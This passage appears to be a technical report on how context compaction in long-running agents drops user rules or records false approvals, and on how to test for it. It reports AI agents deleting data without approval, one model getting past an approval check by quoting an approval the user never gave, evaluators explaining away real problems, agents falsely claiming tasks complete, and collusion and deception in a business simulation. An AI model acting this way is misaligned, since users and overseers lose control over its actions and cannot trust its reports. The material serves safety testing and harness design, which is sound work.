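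Self-reinforcing error is the hardest pattern to establish from records alone, because a difficult job may produce many errors without any of them causing the others. Chu's method addresses this by restoring the same moment in a run and changing only the suspect sentence. Continuing the runs through several more compaction boundaries would show whether one false approval in the migration agent's summary leads to others or stays there until the agent acts on it.

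## Keeping instructions outside the summary

Many developers would call a lost rule an ordinary engineering fault. The only copy of the rule is in text that a model keeps rewriting, so the harness should store another copy and reinsert it after each compaction. This mostly works for rules that the user gives at the start. Instructions given later are harder to protect, and a stored rule may not help if the summary next to it records an approval that nobody gave.

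### Repeating a rule word for word

Chen tested this repair and called it constraint pinning. The harness keeps the rule out of compaction and inserts it word for word after every compaction boundary. In the office scenarios where compaction had led to violations in 30% of episodes, pinning reduced the rate to zero for all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens of a 20,000-token context. Pinning didn't make agents overcautious. Agents with the pinned rule completed 99% of the permitted actions Chen tried, such as emailing someone inside the company, compared with 90% when they had the full history.

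The harness may be able to preserve a rule without recognising it. Chen also tested a method that kept the oldest turn along with the newest ones, and no agent broke a rule. When the harness kept only the newest turns, agents broke the rule in 38% of episodes. If the migration harness keeps the user's first message, the deletion rule passes through all 35 boundaries unchanged. Re-reading the rule from a project file also preserves it, but the file applies to later jobs too, where the user may not want the rule. An agent that can edit the project can often edit the file as well.

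Chen's result of zero violations is probably a best case, because the agents received the forbidden request soon after compaction and took only one action. Repeating the instruction was less effective in the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, where the agent worked for longer and still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session without the reminder, the task in the summary had also changed from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail. Adding the repeated rule to a summary like that would give the agent conflicting instructions to wait and to delete. This conflict could explain some of the gap between the two studies, as could the longer sessions or the different model.

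### Rules that arrive during the run

Suppose the user writes, "leave the invoices table alone until Maria has checked it," after the twelfth boundary. Keeping the first message doesn't protect this rule. Stronger wording helps a little. When Wang and colleagues introduced constraints with "This is an important constraint:", retention in tool-use histories rose from 9% to 22% for gpt-oss-120b with the general prompt.

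The harness could instead keep every message the user writes. An agent that works alone for hours may receive only 40 short messages. At 50 tokens each, they would take up 2,000 tokens, a tenth of the rebuilt context. This becomes impractical if the user chats constantly or pastes in long error logs.

Wang and colleagues built a more selective version. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness attaches after each summary. The model is prompted to keep an instruction only if it would still apply if the user raised something unrelated several turns later, and to discard doubtful cases. The list contained between 90% and 95% of the constraints in the three sets of test histories. Compliance on multiple-choice questions rose from about 54% with the summary alone to between 93% and 96% with the list added.

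The harness copies the list without rewriting it, so rules don't disappear a few at a time. At a catch rate of 93%, a rule has a 93% chance of being there after one boundary and the same chance after 20. But a rule that the small model misses is missing from the list from the start. If a user gives ten rules and the misses are independent, the chance of catching all ten is

0.93^10 ≈ 0.48

or 48%. The list was least reliable for limits on the agent's actions, the category that includes the deletion rule, and caught 88% of them.

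Rules also expire, but Wang and colleagues' method has no step for removing them. It only adds new rules and skips duplicates. After Maria has checked the invoices, the rule to leave them alone will still be on the list. If the harness lets the agent remove expired rules, a false line such as "Maria has finished" could lead it to remove a rule that still applies. It seems safer to require a message from the user before removing a rule.

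Approvals also need to be kept outside the summary. A list of constraints would not include the user's permission to remove duplicates from the test copy, so only the summary would record it. If the summary shortens this to "The user approved removing duplicates", the migration agent could read that next to "Ask the user before deleting customer records" and reasonably conclude that it has already asked. To prevent this, the harness would have to keep the approval in the user's own words, along with the question the user was answering.

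Some harnesses are designed to limit the authority of the whole summary. Min and colleagues reproduce the notice that the open-source Hermes Agent puts before each summary. In it, the agent is instructed to treat the summary as background reference, "NOT as active instructions". The notice may stop an agent from following an invented next step, but it could also lead the agent to ignore a real rule that exists only in the summary.

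### Progress files

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness for software projects that take many context windows. Anthropic had found that "compaction isn't sufficient", even though in theory it should let an agent work indefinitely. Some agents attempted too much at once and ran out of context with the code half-written. Later sessions saw the existing work and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

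Anthropic's solution was to put more of the job's state in the workspace. An initializer agent sets up the project in the first session, and a coding agent then makes a little progress in each session and leaves clear records for the next. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) identifies four additions: a feature list, a version-controlled repository, a progress file and automated browser testing.

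In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic gives another reason compaction fell short. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, and this could continue after compaction. So the harness started a fresh agent with an empty context and a handoff file. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not stop early, and the next harness went back to automatic compaction. A fix can become unnecessary when the model changes, and developers can check whether each part of the harness is still needed by removing one at a time.

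A handoff file is also a summary, and the agent that writes it can leave out a rule or record a mistake. Suppose the migration agent writes "contacts: copied and checked" in its log before it finishes the row check, which then fails. Every later context will have an exact copy of that false statement. The log is also easier to trust than an ordinary summary because it looks like a record of the project.

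The solution is to have someone or something other than the agent make the entry. The script that counts the rows could write both totals and the time to the log, so the agent can't mark the table as checked when 212 rows are missing. For work that a script can't judge, Anthropic uses a separate agent that clicks through the finished application and grades it. Early versions of this evaluator found real problems but then produced reasons to dismiss them and approved the work. Anthropic revised the evaluator's prompt several times before its grading was reasonable.

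### Masking old results

Observation masking replaces each old tool result with a short placeholder. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with summarising on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Masking kept the tool results from the last ten turns. The summariser condensed 21 turns at a time and also left the last ten unchanged. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

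| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

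Both methods cut the cost by about half in most cases. Summaries had no consistent advantage over masking, partly because agents with summaries often worked for longer. Qwen3-Coder took 15% more turns with summaries than with its full history, possibly because the summaries hid signs of failure that would otherwise have made it stop. On a subset of 50 tasks, masking first and summarising only after 43 turns was 7% cheaper than masking alone.

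These settings don't transfer automatically to other harnesses. In OpenHands, masking did badly with a ten-turn window and performed as well as summaries only after the researchers widened it to 58 turns. Both methods kept the original task prompt, so the study doesn't test how well they protect rules. In the migration, masking would leave the user's message about Maria unchanged, but the job would still need summaries eventually.

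Salle and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 with newer models and much longer jobs. At a threshold of 160,000 tokens, no method clearly beat ordinary summaries written by the agent's own model. Also removing old tool results made little difference to scores for reproducing research papers. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, but the change had no clear effect on Claude Opus 4.6's score. The study used only three papers, with two runs on each, so it could easily have missed moderate differences.

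Those scores don't penalize broken rules. Salle and colleagues pooled runs from two other benchmarks and found that average scores stayed about level as the number of compactions rose, but fell when they gave zero to any run that broke a rule. Runs with more compactions were also longer, so this doesn't show that compaction caused the violations.

### Optimising the summary prompt

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) automatically improved the summariser's instructions in *ACON*. They ran an agent on training tasks with and without compression and collected the tasks it solved only without compression. A model compared the two histories of each task, described what the compression had lost, and rewrote the instructions. In a second round, the model identified the information the agent had used in successful compressed runs and revised the instructions to produce shorter summaries based on that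 information.

On 168 AppWorld tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 56.0% with its full history, 43.5% with a general summary prompt and 56.5% with the optimised prompt. On the 63 hardest of these tasks, it solved 30.2% with the optimised prompt and 39.7% with the full history. Compression reduced the largest context from about 9,900 tokens to 7,300. Even before compression, these contexts were far smaller than the migration agent's.

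The optimisation cost less than $2 per benchmark, plus about $20 to run the AppWorld training tasks. With a small model as the summariser, the estimated cost per task fell from $0.33 to $0.29. That estimate leaves out caching, which would make using the full history cheaper.

This method has the same weakness as training on task success. If the agent loses the deletion rule but still completes the migration, there is no failure to learn from in the first round. The second round could make things worse, because a prohibition that never came up looks like unused information.

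### Searching the old history

A harness can also save the full history and let the agent search it. *Building an internal agent* describes a system that does this by adding the previous context as a virtual file after each compaction. Nothing is permanently lost, but this may not solve the whole problem.

Letting agents retrieve their earlier history has not improved their performance in tests. Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to disk before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. The two models with the largest context windows scored about the same on research papers as before, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Kang and colleagues tested a different form of retrieval, which automatically selected the past steps most similar to the current one. Agents using it solved 27.4% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 45.8% when they simply kept the most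 recent steps, perhaps because similarity is a poor guide to what an agent needs next.

An agent that has lost the deletion rule also has no particular reason to look for it. Suppose the rule has a 36% chance of surviving 20 boundaries, and a search finds a missing rule 90% of the time. If the agent searches before one deletion in ten, the chance that it has the rule when it deletes something is

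0.36 + 0.64 × 0.10 × 0.90 ≈ 0.42

or 42%. If the harness runs the search before every deletion, the chance rises to about 94%. So most of the benefit depends on what triggers the search. Retrieval is more useful when the agent knows what it is missing, for example when it wants to reread the error messages from the first table.

### Checking the summary

A second model can compare each summary with its source before the agent continues. Salle and colleagues' test of their judging model suggests how reliable this check would be. A person independently checked 110 summaries for the three ProgramBench rules and disagreed with the model 21 times. In 16 of those cases, the model had marked a rule as present when the person considered it missing.

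That judge was given the rules to look for. A checker without a list must first find the rules in the history, which the summariser has just failed to do. If the harness already has a list, it can simply insert the rules. Checking is therefore more useful for finding false statements, such as the unsupported lines that Min and Chen removed, than for finding missing rules.

If the twentieth summary contains a false approval, a checker that compares the twenty-first with its immediate source will find support for the approval, because that source includes the twentieth summary. To catch the error, the checker would have to read the stored transcript, which by then is too long for one call. The harness could limit the work by requiring every approval in the summary to include a quotation from the user's message and the message's number. Salle and colleagues required the same evidence when they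 had a model extract constraints from real sessions. An ordinary program can confirm that the quotation is real, but someone still has to judge whether "yes, remove them" applied to the test copy or the live database.

### Enforcing a rule in software

In Wang and colleagues' inbox, the delete tool worked without any approval, so the instruction to wait was the only protection. The migration harness could handle every delete command like this:

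```
when the agent asks to delete rows:
    if the user has approved deleting these rows from this database:
        run the command
    otherwise:
        block it and ask the user
```

The approval has to come from a record that the agent can't write to. Then, even if the summary omits the rule or contains a false approval, the command won't run. In the inbox experiment, such a check would have turned every unauthorised deletion into a request for approval.

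In ProgramBench runs that were clean before the first compaction, Salle and colleagues found 26 later violations, all of the rule against using the internet. Agents broke that rule in 3 cases where the latest summary still included it, so better summaries would not have prevented every violation, but blocking network access probably would have.

Software can enforce only what the developer has defined, and there are many ways to lose a customer record. The agent could overwrite it, merge it with another customer's, or drop the whole table. It could also write an import script that skips the 212 rows as apparent duplicates. The script runs no delete command, but those customers will be gone once the company switches off the old database. A check that every old customer ID exists in the new database would catch this.

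Too many requests for approval can also weaken the protection, since a user who gets 40 in an hour may stop reading them. Some instructions can't be enforced by blocking a command. "Keep the design simple" depends on judgment at every step, so the agent has to remember it, and a reviewer has to check the result.

### Which states still need testing

A repair that works regardless of what the models write can make a class of states safe to ignore. Copying the first message and blocking a command both work this way, and an ordinary software test can confirm that the harness does them correctly. The other repairs depend on a model to recognise a rule, write an accurate log, decide to search or notice an error. They can make bad states rarer, but they also create new ones.

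| Repair | States it removes | States that still need testing |
|---|---|---|
| First message kept word for word | Those without a rule from that message | The rule is there, but the summary contradicts it |
| List of later rules | None completely | The list lacks a rule or contains an expired one |
| Progress file | None completely | The file doesn't match the workspace |
| Searchable history | None completely | The agent has no reason to search |
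| Summary check | None completely | A false statement has passed the check |
| Approval required for deletion | Those in which a blocked command could run | The agent can cause the same loss another way |

Testing a migration agent on a summary that lacks the deletion rule is no longer very informative once the agent has the first and last of these repairs. A better test would keep the rule in the context, add a line stating that the user approved removing duplicates, and leave the 212 rows missing from the new table. The tester could then see whether the agent asks about the rows, tries to delete them, or leaves them out of the new database.

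## Why short tests rarely include a compaction

A developer who tests the migration agent on a small part of the job, with a fresh copy of the database, will never see that state, because the false approval and the missing rows both take time to arise. At 2,000 tokens a step, a 50,000-token test ends after 25 steps, but the harness doesn't compact until step 80. A 200,000-token test runs for 100 steps, so it includes one compaction and leaves 20 steps to observe what the agent does afterward.

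| Test or job | Steps | Boundaries | Steps after the first boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000-token test | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 200,000-token test | 100 | 1 | 20 |
| Full migration, 5 million tokens | 2,500 | 35 | 2,420 |

In the full migration, 97% of the steps come after the first boundary, and the shorter test contains none of them.

### Running the short test more often

Repeating a short test does help catch some rare failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a case from the company's own use in which a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval. Fable 5.1 got past the check by quoting an approval the user had never written. Anthropic found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

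Suppose the behaviour had a 0.01% chance of occurring at every step. A 25-step test would have a 0.25% chance of showing it, and the 2,500-step migration would have a 22% chance. But 100 of the short tests together would also have a 22% chance, because they contain the same number of steps as the migration.

This works only for failures that can happen at any step. A thousand runs of the 50,000-token test use ten times as many tokens as the migration and still don't cross a single boundary. Let p be the share of opportunities to delete records on which the agent breaks the rule before the first boundary, and s the share afterwards. If the opportunities are spread evenly over the job, the overall rate is

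0.032 × p + 0.968 × s

If the agent asks first in all 1,000 short tests, p is very probably below 0.3%. The tests don't measure s, so the overall rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 97%. In Chen's office scenarios, for example, the models broke rules after a compaction but never with the full history, so more episodes with the full history would not have exposed the problem.

A thousand runs of the 200,000-token test would be far more useful, since they would measure the first boundary well. But they wouldn't measure later boundaries, such as the twentieth, where losses can be larger or smaller.

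Running the agent all the way to the twentieth boundary is slow and expensive. It takes 1,410 steps, which is almost 12 hours at 30 seconds a step, compared with about 12 minutes for the short test. The model would process roughly 126 million tokens, counting the ones it rereads at every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so the long run would cost about $1,000 and the short one $5. Caching would cut both figures considerably, but observing the twentieth boundary 100 times would still be expensive unless the tester can start the agent there directly.

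### What system cards report

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the report it published on testing the new model, shows that some of its safety testing does include compaction.

Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated audit. One model invents a situation, plays the user, often simulates the tools, and tries to elicit bad behaviour from the model under test. Another model scores the result on several dozen measures, including ignoring explicit constraints, bypassing approval and falsely claiming that a task is complete. Mythos 5.1 went through about 4,100 of these investigations. Anthropic lists very long runs among the audit's blind spots and notes that compaction can change how models act. "We simulate compaction," it writes, "but we have more limited coverage of long trajectories."

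The published scores can't show what compaction does, because Anthropic averages them over all the investigations. Suppose that 2% of the investigations include a compaction, and that the score for ignoring constraints, where higher is worse and the maximum is 10, averages 5 in those and 1 in the rest. The overall average is then

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08

which looks almost the same as a model that obeys its constraints equally well after compaction. These numbers are invented, but any average over mostly short episodes has this problem. A separate score for the investigations with a compaction would fix it, even if there were only a hundred of them.

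Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier Claude models did, but it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5. The second result is worrying for the migration because, once the original conversation is gone, the agent can't verify the statement in its own summary that "the user approved removing duplicates".

Blind spots on such a list can get attention quickly. The list also included impossible tasks, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a November card with a section dedicated to them.

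OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks are probably more varied than handwritten scenarios, and some may be long. But we can't tell from the total how many filled the context window, and one overall count has the same weakness as Anthropic's average. OpenAI later added a caution to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

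Security tests have a related gap. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, built a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that place hostile instructions in material an agent reads. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. Anthropic's description of the benchmark doesn't say how long the episodes were. The result is good evidence that the model resists a hostile instruction when it first reads one, but weaker evidence that it would resist one that enters a summary, loses its source and reappears 70 steps later under "Decisions".

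*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, discusses an earlier Claude model for which Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use. The most concerning behaviours appeared only after that review, during monitored internal use, and Anthropic acknowledged that long, networked runs had been hard to test beforehand. Some single jobs now take more than 24 hours, which is longer than the entire review.

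### Long tests of capability

Developers do run long tests, but mostly to find out what a model can achieve. Proximal's FrontierSWE v2 has 34 engineering and research tasks, such as translating a large physics program into another programming language. The strongest models often work on each task for close to 20 hours. Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table compares this with other long tests.

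| Test | Length of an attempt | Compaction | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | Often close to 20 hours | Not specified | Success at the task |
| ProgramBench, Fable 5.1 | Up to 1 million tokens | Not specified | Hidden tests passed |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Mythos Preview | Up to 3 million tokens | At 50,000 tokens | Correct answers |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Fable 5.1 | Up to 1 million tokens | Off | Correct answers |

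"Not specified" means that Anthropic's description of the benchmark doesn't mention compaction, which leaves open whether the harness used it.

A test can include many compactions and still miss the failures that matter here. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects, is an example. The settings for Mythos Preview come from *Section 6*, a summary of that model's card. An attempt that used all 3 million tokens in contexts of 50,000 would cross 59 compaction boundaries, more than the migration does. But the exam shows little about lost rules, because a model answering a physics question has no customer records to delete and nobody to ask for permission.

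Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of ProgramBench's hidden tests, but you can't tell from that figure alone whether the agent followed the benchmark's three rules while it worked. Salle and colleagues used the same benchmark to count how often summaries lost those rules.

A model can score well while behaving badly. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and tries to make money. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a short outside summary, reports that Opus 4.6 earned $8,017, up from a previous best of $5,478. It also lists price collusion, deception and false claims among the model's problems, and attributes them to a stronger drive to win by any means. These behaviors don't necessarily lower a score measured in dollars, and some could raise it.

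A capability test can also measure restraint. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, counts any change to a file outside the task's scope as a failure, even if the change is correct. When Fable 5.1 spent more effort on each task, its code passed more correctness checks. But from high effort upwards its overall score fell, because it sometimes made small changes nobody had requested, such as editing a documentation page. If the benchmark had measured only correctness, the extra effort would have looked like a clear improvement.

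Benchmark designers also have a good reason to keep compaction from affecting their results. If two models use different harnesses, a difference in compaction could look like a difference in ability. Anthropic welcomes the newest version of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, partly because compaction strategy now affects scores less. But someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a customer database needs to know how the model and harness behave together, including what the harness does to the user's instructions.

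### When the context is short again

If context length is the only concern, short tests already cover an agent after compaction, because its context is short again. The migration's rebuilt context holds 20,000 tokens, about as much as a new agent has after ten steps. Models tend to become less reliable as their input grows, so the agent may well be more reliable just after compaction than just before it.

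The two contexts hold very different information, though. After ten steps, the new agent has the user's message, every command it has run, and a database it has hardly changed. After the twentieth boundary, the migration agent has a 3,000-token summary of 1,410 steps, a partly filled database with some errors, and an approval whose scope is unclear. The new agent has made few commitments and done little work that it could be wrong about.

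In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, removing the constraints from a summary hardly changed its length but caused unauthorised actions in most runs. The workspace matters too. Pakhomov and colleagues tested false records of database writes, which did harm because they didn't match the database, not because they were hard to read.

Short tests are still worth running first. If an agent deletes records even when its context contains a clear rule against it, there is little point in studying its twentieth summary. Tests of behavior after compaction can also be short, because the rebuilt context is short and a test can start from it. To do this, the tester has to produce the right summary and a matching workspace.

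### Whether larger windows will solve the problem

With a 1-million-token window and a trigger at 90%, the migration crosses 5 compaction boundaries rather than 35. A job that stays below the trigger crosses none, and that may well be true of most everyday requests to a coding agent.

On longer jobs, larger windows reduce the number of boundaries much more than they reduce the amount of work done after one. If the harness first compacts at T tokens and the job adds L tokens in total, the share of the work that comes after the first boundary is

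1 − T/L

For the migration, raising T from 160,000 to 900,000 lowers this share only from 97% to 82%, but the 200,000-token test that used to cross one boundary now crosses none. A developer who moves to a larger window without lengthening the tests could lose their only coverage of compaction.

Fewer boundaries should help the deletion rule survive. At a retention rate of 95% per boundary, it has a 77% chance of surviving 5 boundaries and a 17% chance of surviving 35. But each summariser now has to find the rule in up to 900,000 tokens, and Wang and colleagues found that retention fell as the history grew. If retention dropped to 70% per boundary, the rule would have only a 17% chance of surviving 5 boundaries, so the larger window would not improve its chances.

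Jobs are getting longer as well. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step, in 30 hours. For a single agent to work that long in one 1-million-token context, it could add only about 9 tokens a second, including everything it read. That is one of the migration's 2,000-token steps every three and a half minutes. (Several agents sharing the work could each stay within the limit.)

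Commercial users also leave agents running for long periods. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was founded on the bet that agents should run in the cloud for hours at a time, according to Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*. On one migration, Fable 5 began by stating the invariants (conditions that had to remain true) and then followed them. Restating rules may help them get into the next summary, although a customer story is weak evidence of how often a model restates them.

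Harnesses don't always use the whole window either. In the exam runs with Mythos Preview, the harness compacted the context at 50,000 tokens, a twentieth of the 1 million that the public API allowed. Developers who want cheaper or more reliable calls have reason to keep compacting early, however large windows become.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills. Earlier models used compaction to summarise their work. Retrieval could return the user's exact words, which a summary often doesn't. But an agent can fail to look for a rule it has to retrieve, so the new method needs its own tests at the point where the window fills. Results from agents that continue from summaries may not apply to it.

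## Building post-compaction states for tests

To test the migration agent at its tenth compaction boundary, a tester has to give it the rebuilt context and matching workspace it would find there. The most realistic way to get both is to run the agent that far. The easiest is to write the summary by hand, and four other methods fall between these two.

### Running the agent to the boundary

The tester puts the deletion rule in the first message, starts the migration and lets the harness compact the context as usual. At the tenth compaction boundary, the tester saves the rebuilt context, both databases, the files and any running programs. Each trial starts from a fresh copy of that state, so a hundred trials need only one long run.

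The tenth boundary comes after

160,000 + 9 × 140,000 = 1,420,000

new tokens, or 710 steps, which take about 6 hours at 30 seconds a step. Counting re-read tokens and the summariser's reading, the models process about 65 million tokens on the way. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, that costs $520 before caching.

States reached this way can contain any fault that real use produces, including ones the tester didn't think of. However, rare faults are expensive to find. If one run in 50 loses the deletion rule by the tenth boundary, the tester would spend about $26,000 on average to see it happen once.

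Wang and colleagues used this method in their inbox experiment, stopping at the first boundary. They combined 31 emails from an existing security benchmark with 429 from Enron. The inbox came to 157,000 tokens, so an agent that read all of it would pass the 100,000-token threshold. They replaced any session that ended before compaction, so their results describe only sessions in which the agent read enough to trigger it.

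### Compacting early

A lower threshold brings the boundaries closer together. Suppose the tester sets it to 50,000 tokens, the lowest that Claude's API allows, and the rebuilt context stays at 20,000. The agent then reaches the tenth boundary after 320,000 new tokens and 160 steps, which take 80 minutes and cost about $47.

With a low compaction threshold, the agent reaches its tenth boundary after less than a quarter of the usual work, so the workspace contains fewer finished tables and fewer mistakes. Each summary is also easier to write, because the summariser reads 50,000 tokens rather than 160,000. A low threshold therefore probably understates how often a single compaction loses the rule. It could still overstate the loss over a whole migration, because the agent would cross about 165 boundaries instead of 35.

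When Salle and colleagues set the threshold to 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. In ProgramBench, the summaries had lost an average of 2.41 of the three rules by the fifteenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth, though few runs lasted that long. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely compacted because its context grew so slowly, so its runs provided little evidence about compaction. A tester should check how fast a model's context grows before choosing its threshold.

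The tester can also force a compaction at a chosen point. Chen and colleagues did this in CompAct-Bench, which has 200 search, coding and office tasks. They kept only tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its runs, recorded one successful run of each, and cut it off a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. Twelve models each condensed the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued three times from each summary, in a workspace restored to its state at the cut. It could take no more actions than the recorded run had left.

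On average, 56.7% of the continuations succeeded, rising to 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Success on search tasks fell from 52.9% at the earliest cut to 34.6% at the latest. Success on coding tasks rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, probably because more of the progress was in files by the later cuts.

These figures may overstate the damage from compaction. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing all three screening runs, and would still fail one in five continuations without compaction. It might also need a few more actions than the recorded run did. Continuing from the same points with the full history would show how much of the loss was due to compaction. CompAct-Bench keeps the original instructions word for word, so it tests the loss of evidence and progress but not the loss of the user's rules.

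### Summarising a generated history

Instead of running the agent, the tester can assemble a history and give it to the real summariser. For the migration, this history could be 160,000 tokens of logs from similar jobs, with the deletion rule added to the first message. Each summary costs $1.28 in input tokens, so the tester can afford hundreds.

Wang and colleagues used this method in ConPACT. They built each long history by joining chats on similar topics, so that the subject wouldn't jump at random. They combined 50 histories with 15 constraints to get 750 cases for each type of history. Longer histories cost more, and their experiment with 220,000-token histories and GPT-5.4-mini cost about $800.

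This method measures how often the summariser loses a rule, but no agent has worked under the rule in these histories, so none has had a chance to repeat it. A joined history also has no matching workspace, so the tester would have to build one before an agent could continue the job.

To study later compaction boundaries, the tester can add 140,000 tokens of new work to the rebuilt context and summarise again. Ten rounds use 1.6 million input tokens and cost about $13. Without new work, the summariser can copy the previous summary. The prompt may also have to change after the first round. Min and colleagues describe one OpenClaw prompt for the first summary and another for adding new turns to an existing summary.

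*What Compaction Destroys* tested repeated compaction across 20 agent configurations. Claude Code's compaction with Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of safety rules after one round and 10% after five. If every round had kept 53%, only 4% would have been left after five, so the later rounds lost a smaller share on average than the first. In Chen's office scenarios, the rate at which agents broke rules rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds.

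A generated history can't show how an agent's actions make an error worse. If a summary wrongly says that something was approved, the new work won't show the agent acting on that approval, because the tester prepared the work in advance. Letting the agent do some of the work between rounds could reduce this problem.

### Editing or writing a summary

A tester who already has a real summary can change one item in it to see whether that item affects what the agent does. Chen tried this with GLM-5.1. When a rule was visible in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, the agent never broke it. When the summary omitted the rule, the agent broke it in 60% of episodes, and when the rule was restored to the same summary, in none. But editing a summary doesn't show how often the summariser would have made the same change.

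Some providers make summaries harder to edit. Claude's API rejects changes to a signed summary, but Anthropic lets developers send their own summary as an ordinary message. The tester should send both the edited and unedited versions this way so that they have the same format. The tester can't edit OpenAI's encrypted items, but can remove the rule from the history before compacting it. The items made with and without the rule may also differ in other ways, so the tester would need many of each to average out those differences.

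Writing the whole summary by hand takes perhaps an hour and can produce states that real runs rarely reach. It's a good way to check whether a false approval is dangerous before starting long runs. But the writer knows what the test is about and may make the important line too prominent. A handwritten summary also isn't evidence that a real summariser would write anything like it.

The table compares the input costs of the six methods, assuming that the tester can reuse existing logs for the generated histories.

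| Method | Input tokens | Cost | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the agent to the tenth boundary | 65 million | $520 | Finding faults nobody predicted |
| Lower the threshold to 50,000 | 5.9 million | $47 | Observing many boundaries in one run |
| Summarise a generated history once | 160,000 | $1.28 | Measuring loss at one boundary |
| Summarise ten times, adding new work | 1.6 million | $13 | Measuring loss over many boundaries |
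| Edit a real summary | None beyond the original | $0 | Testing the effect of one item |
| Write a summary by hand | None | $0 | Trying out a rare state |

The state is only about 20,000 tokens long, whereas running the agent to the tenth boundary takes 1.42 million new tokens. Running the agent for ten steps from that state costs another $2.32.

### A test of the deletion rule

Suppose the tester wants to know whether the migration agent will delete customer records after its twentieth boundary. A full test could go like this:

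1. Define the failure before running any trials. Here, the agent fails if it removes a customer record from the old database without asking the user. Merging two records or overwriting one also counts.

2. Build the workspace. The new database has 41 finished tables and a contacts table with 212 rows missing. All 212 belong to real customers who happen to share a name with someone else, so deleting them would do harm. Delete commands work, but only on a copy of the data.

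3. Create the summary with one of the six methods. The test harness should keep the same messages word for word as the real one. When UK AISI's Inspect summarises a history, for example, it preserves the input messages. A tester who used it in place of a harness that summarises everything would find the rule intact every time.

4. Check that the summary and the workspace agree. A script can count the finished tables and the missing rows. Any accidental mismatch could distract the agent or make it suspicious, and the tester would then be measuring its response to the mismatch.

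5. Resume the agent with its usual system prompt and tools. The first message should be neutral, such as "Continue." In CompAct-Bench's coding tasks, it also explains that the workspace contains the earlier work and tells the agent not to reset it. It shouldn't mention deletion or approval.

6. Give the agent an occasion to break the rule. The row check lists the 212 old records beside the customers with the same names, and it won't pass until the two tables have equal counts. Deleting the records from the old table would make it pass.

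7. Score what the agent does to the database. A trial ends when the agent asks the user, removes a record or has taken 20 steps. The tester should report separately any trials in which the agent never ran the row check, because it had no occasion to break the rule.

A test can prompt the forbidden action more or less directly. Chen gave the agent all the information it needed and told it to finish with a single tool call, so it couldn't decline just because something was missing. A program then checked the call for the forbidden effect, such as an email address outside the company. Wang and colleagues left their agent to work through the inbox in sessions of up to 800 turns. Chen's design gives a clear result in every trial, while the inbox experiment also shows whether the agent does something forbidden without a direct request.

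Only the context supplied to the agent should change between trials. Min and Chen did this by fixing the agent's model, settings and tools. They also froze their prompt templates and recorded a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the prompts in each run to detect accidental changes in wording.

### Matched versions of the summary

To find out whether the missing rule causes the deletions, the tester writes three versions of the summary that differ only in the rule. The first keeps the original wording, the second weakens it to "Take care when deleting customer records", and the third omits the rule.

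The twentieth summary also mentioned an approval to remove duplicates from the test copy. The tester should take that line out of all three versions, because the agent could read it as permission to delete the 212 records. The tester can add it back in a separate test.

The uncompacted control uses the context as it was just before compaction. At the twentieth boundary, that context is 160,000 tokens long and begins with the nineteenth summary, which must still contain the rule. The 200,000-token window leaves room for about 20 more steps with compaction turned off. Comparing against this control measures only the effect of the twentieth compaction. To compare a summary with the complete original history, the tester must run the test at the first boundary.

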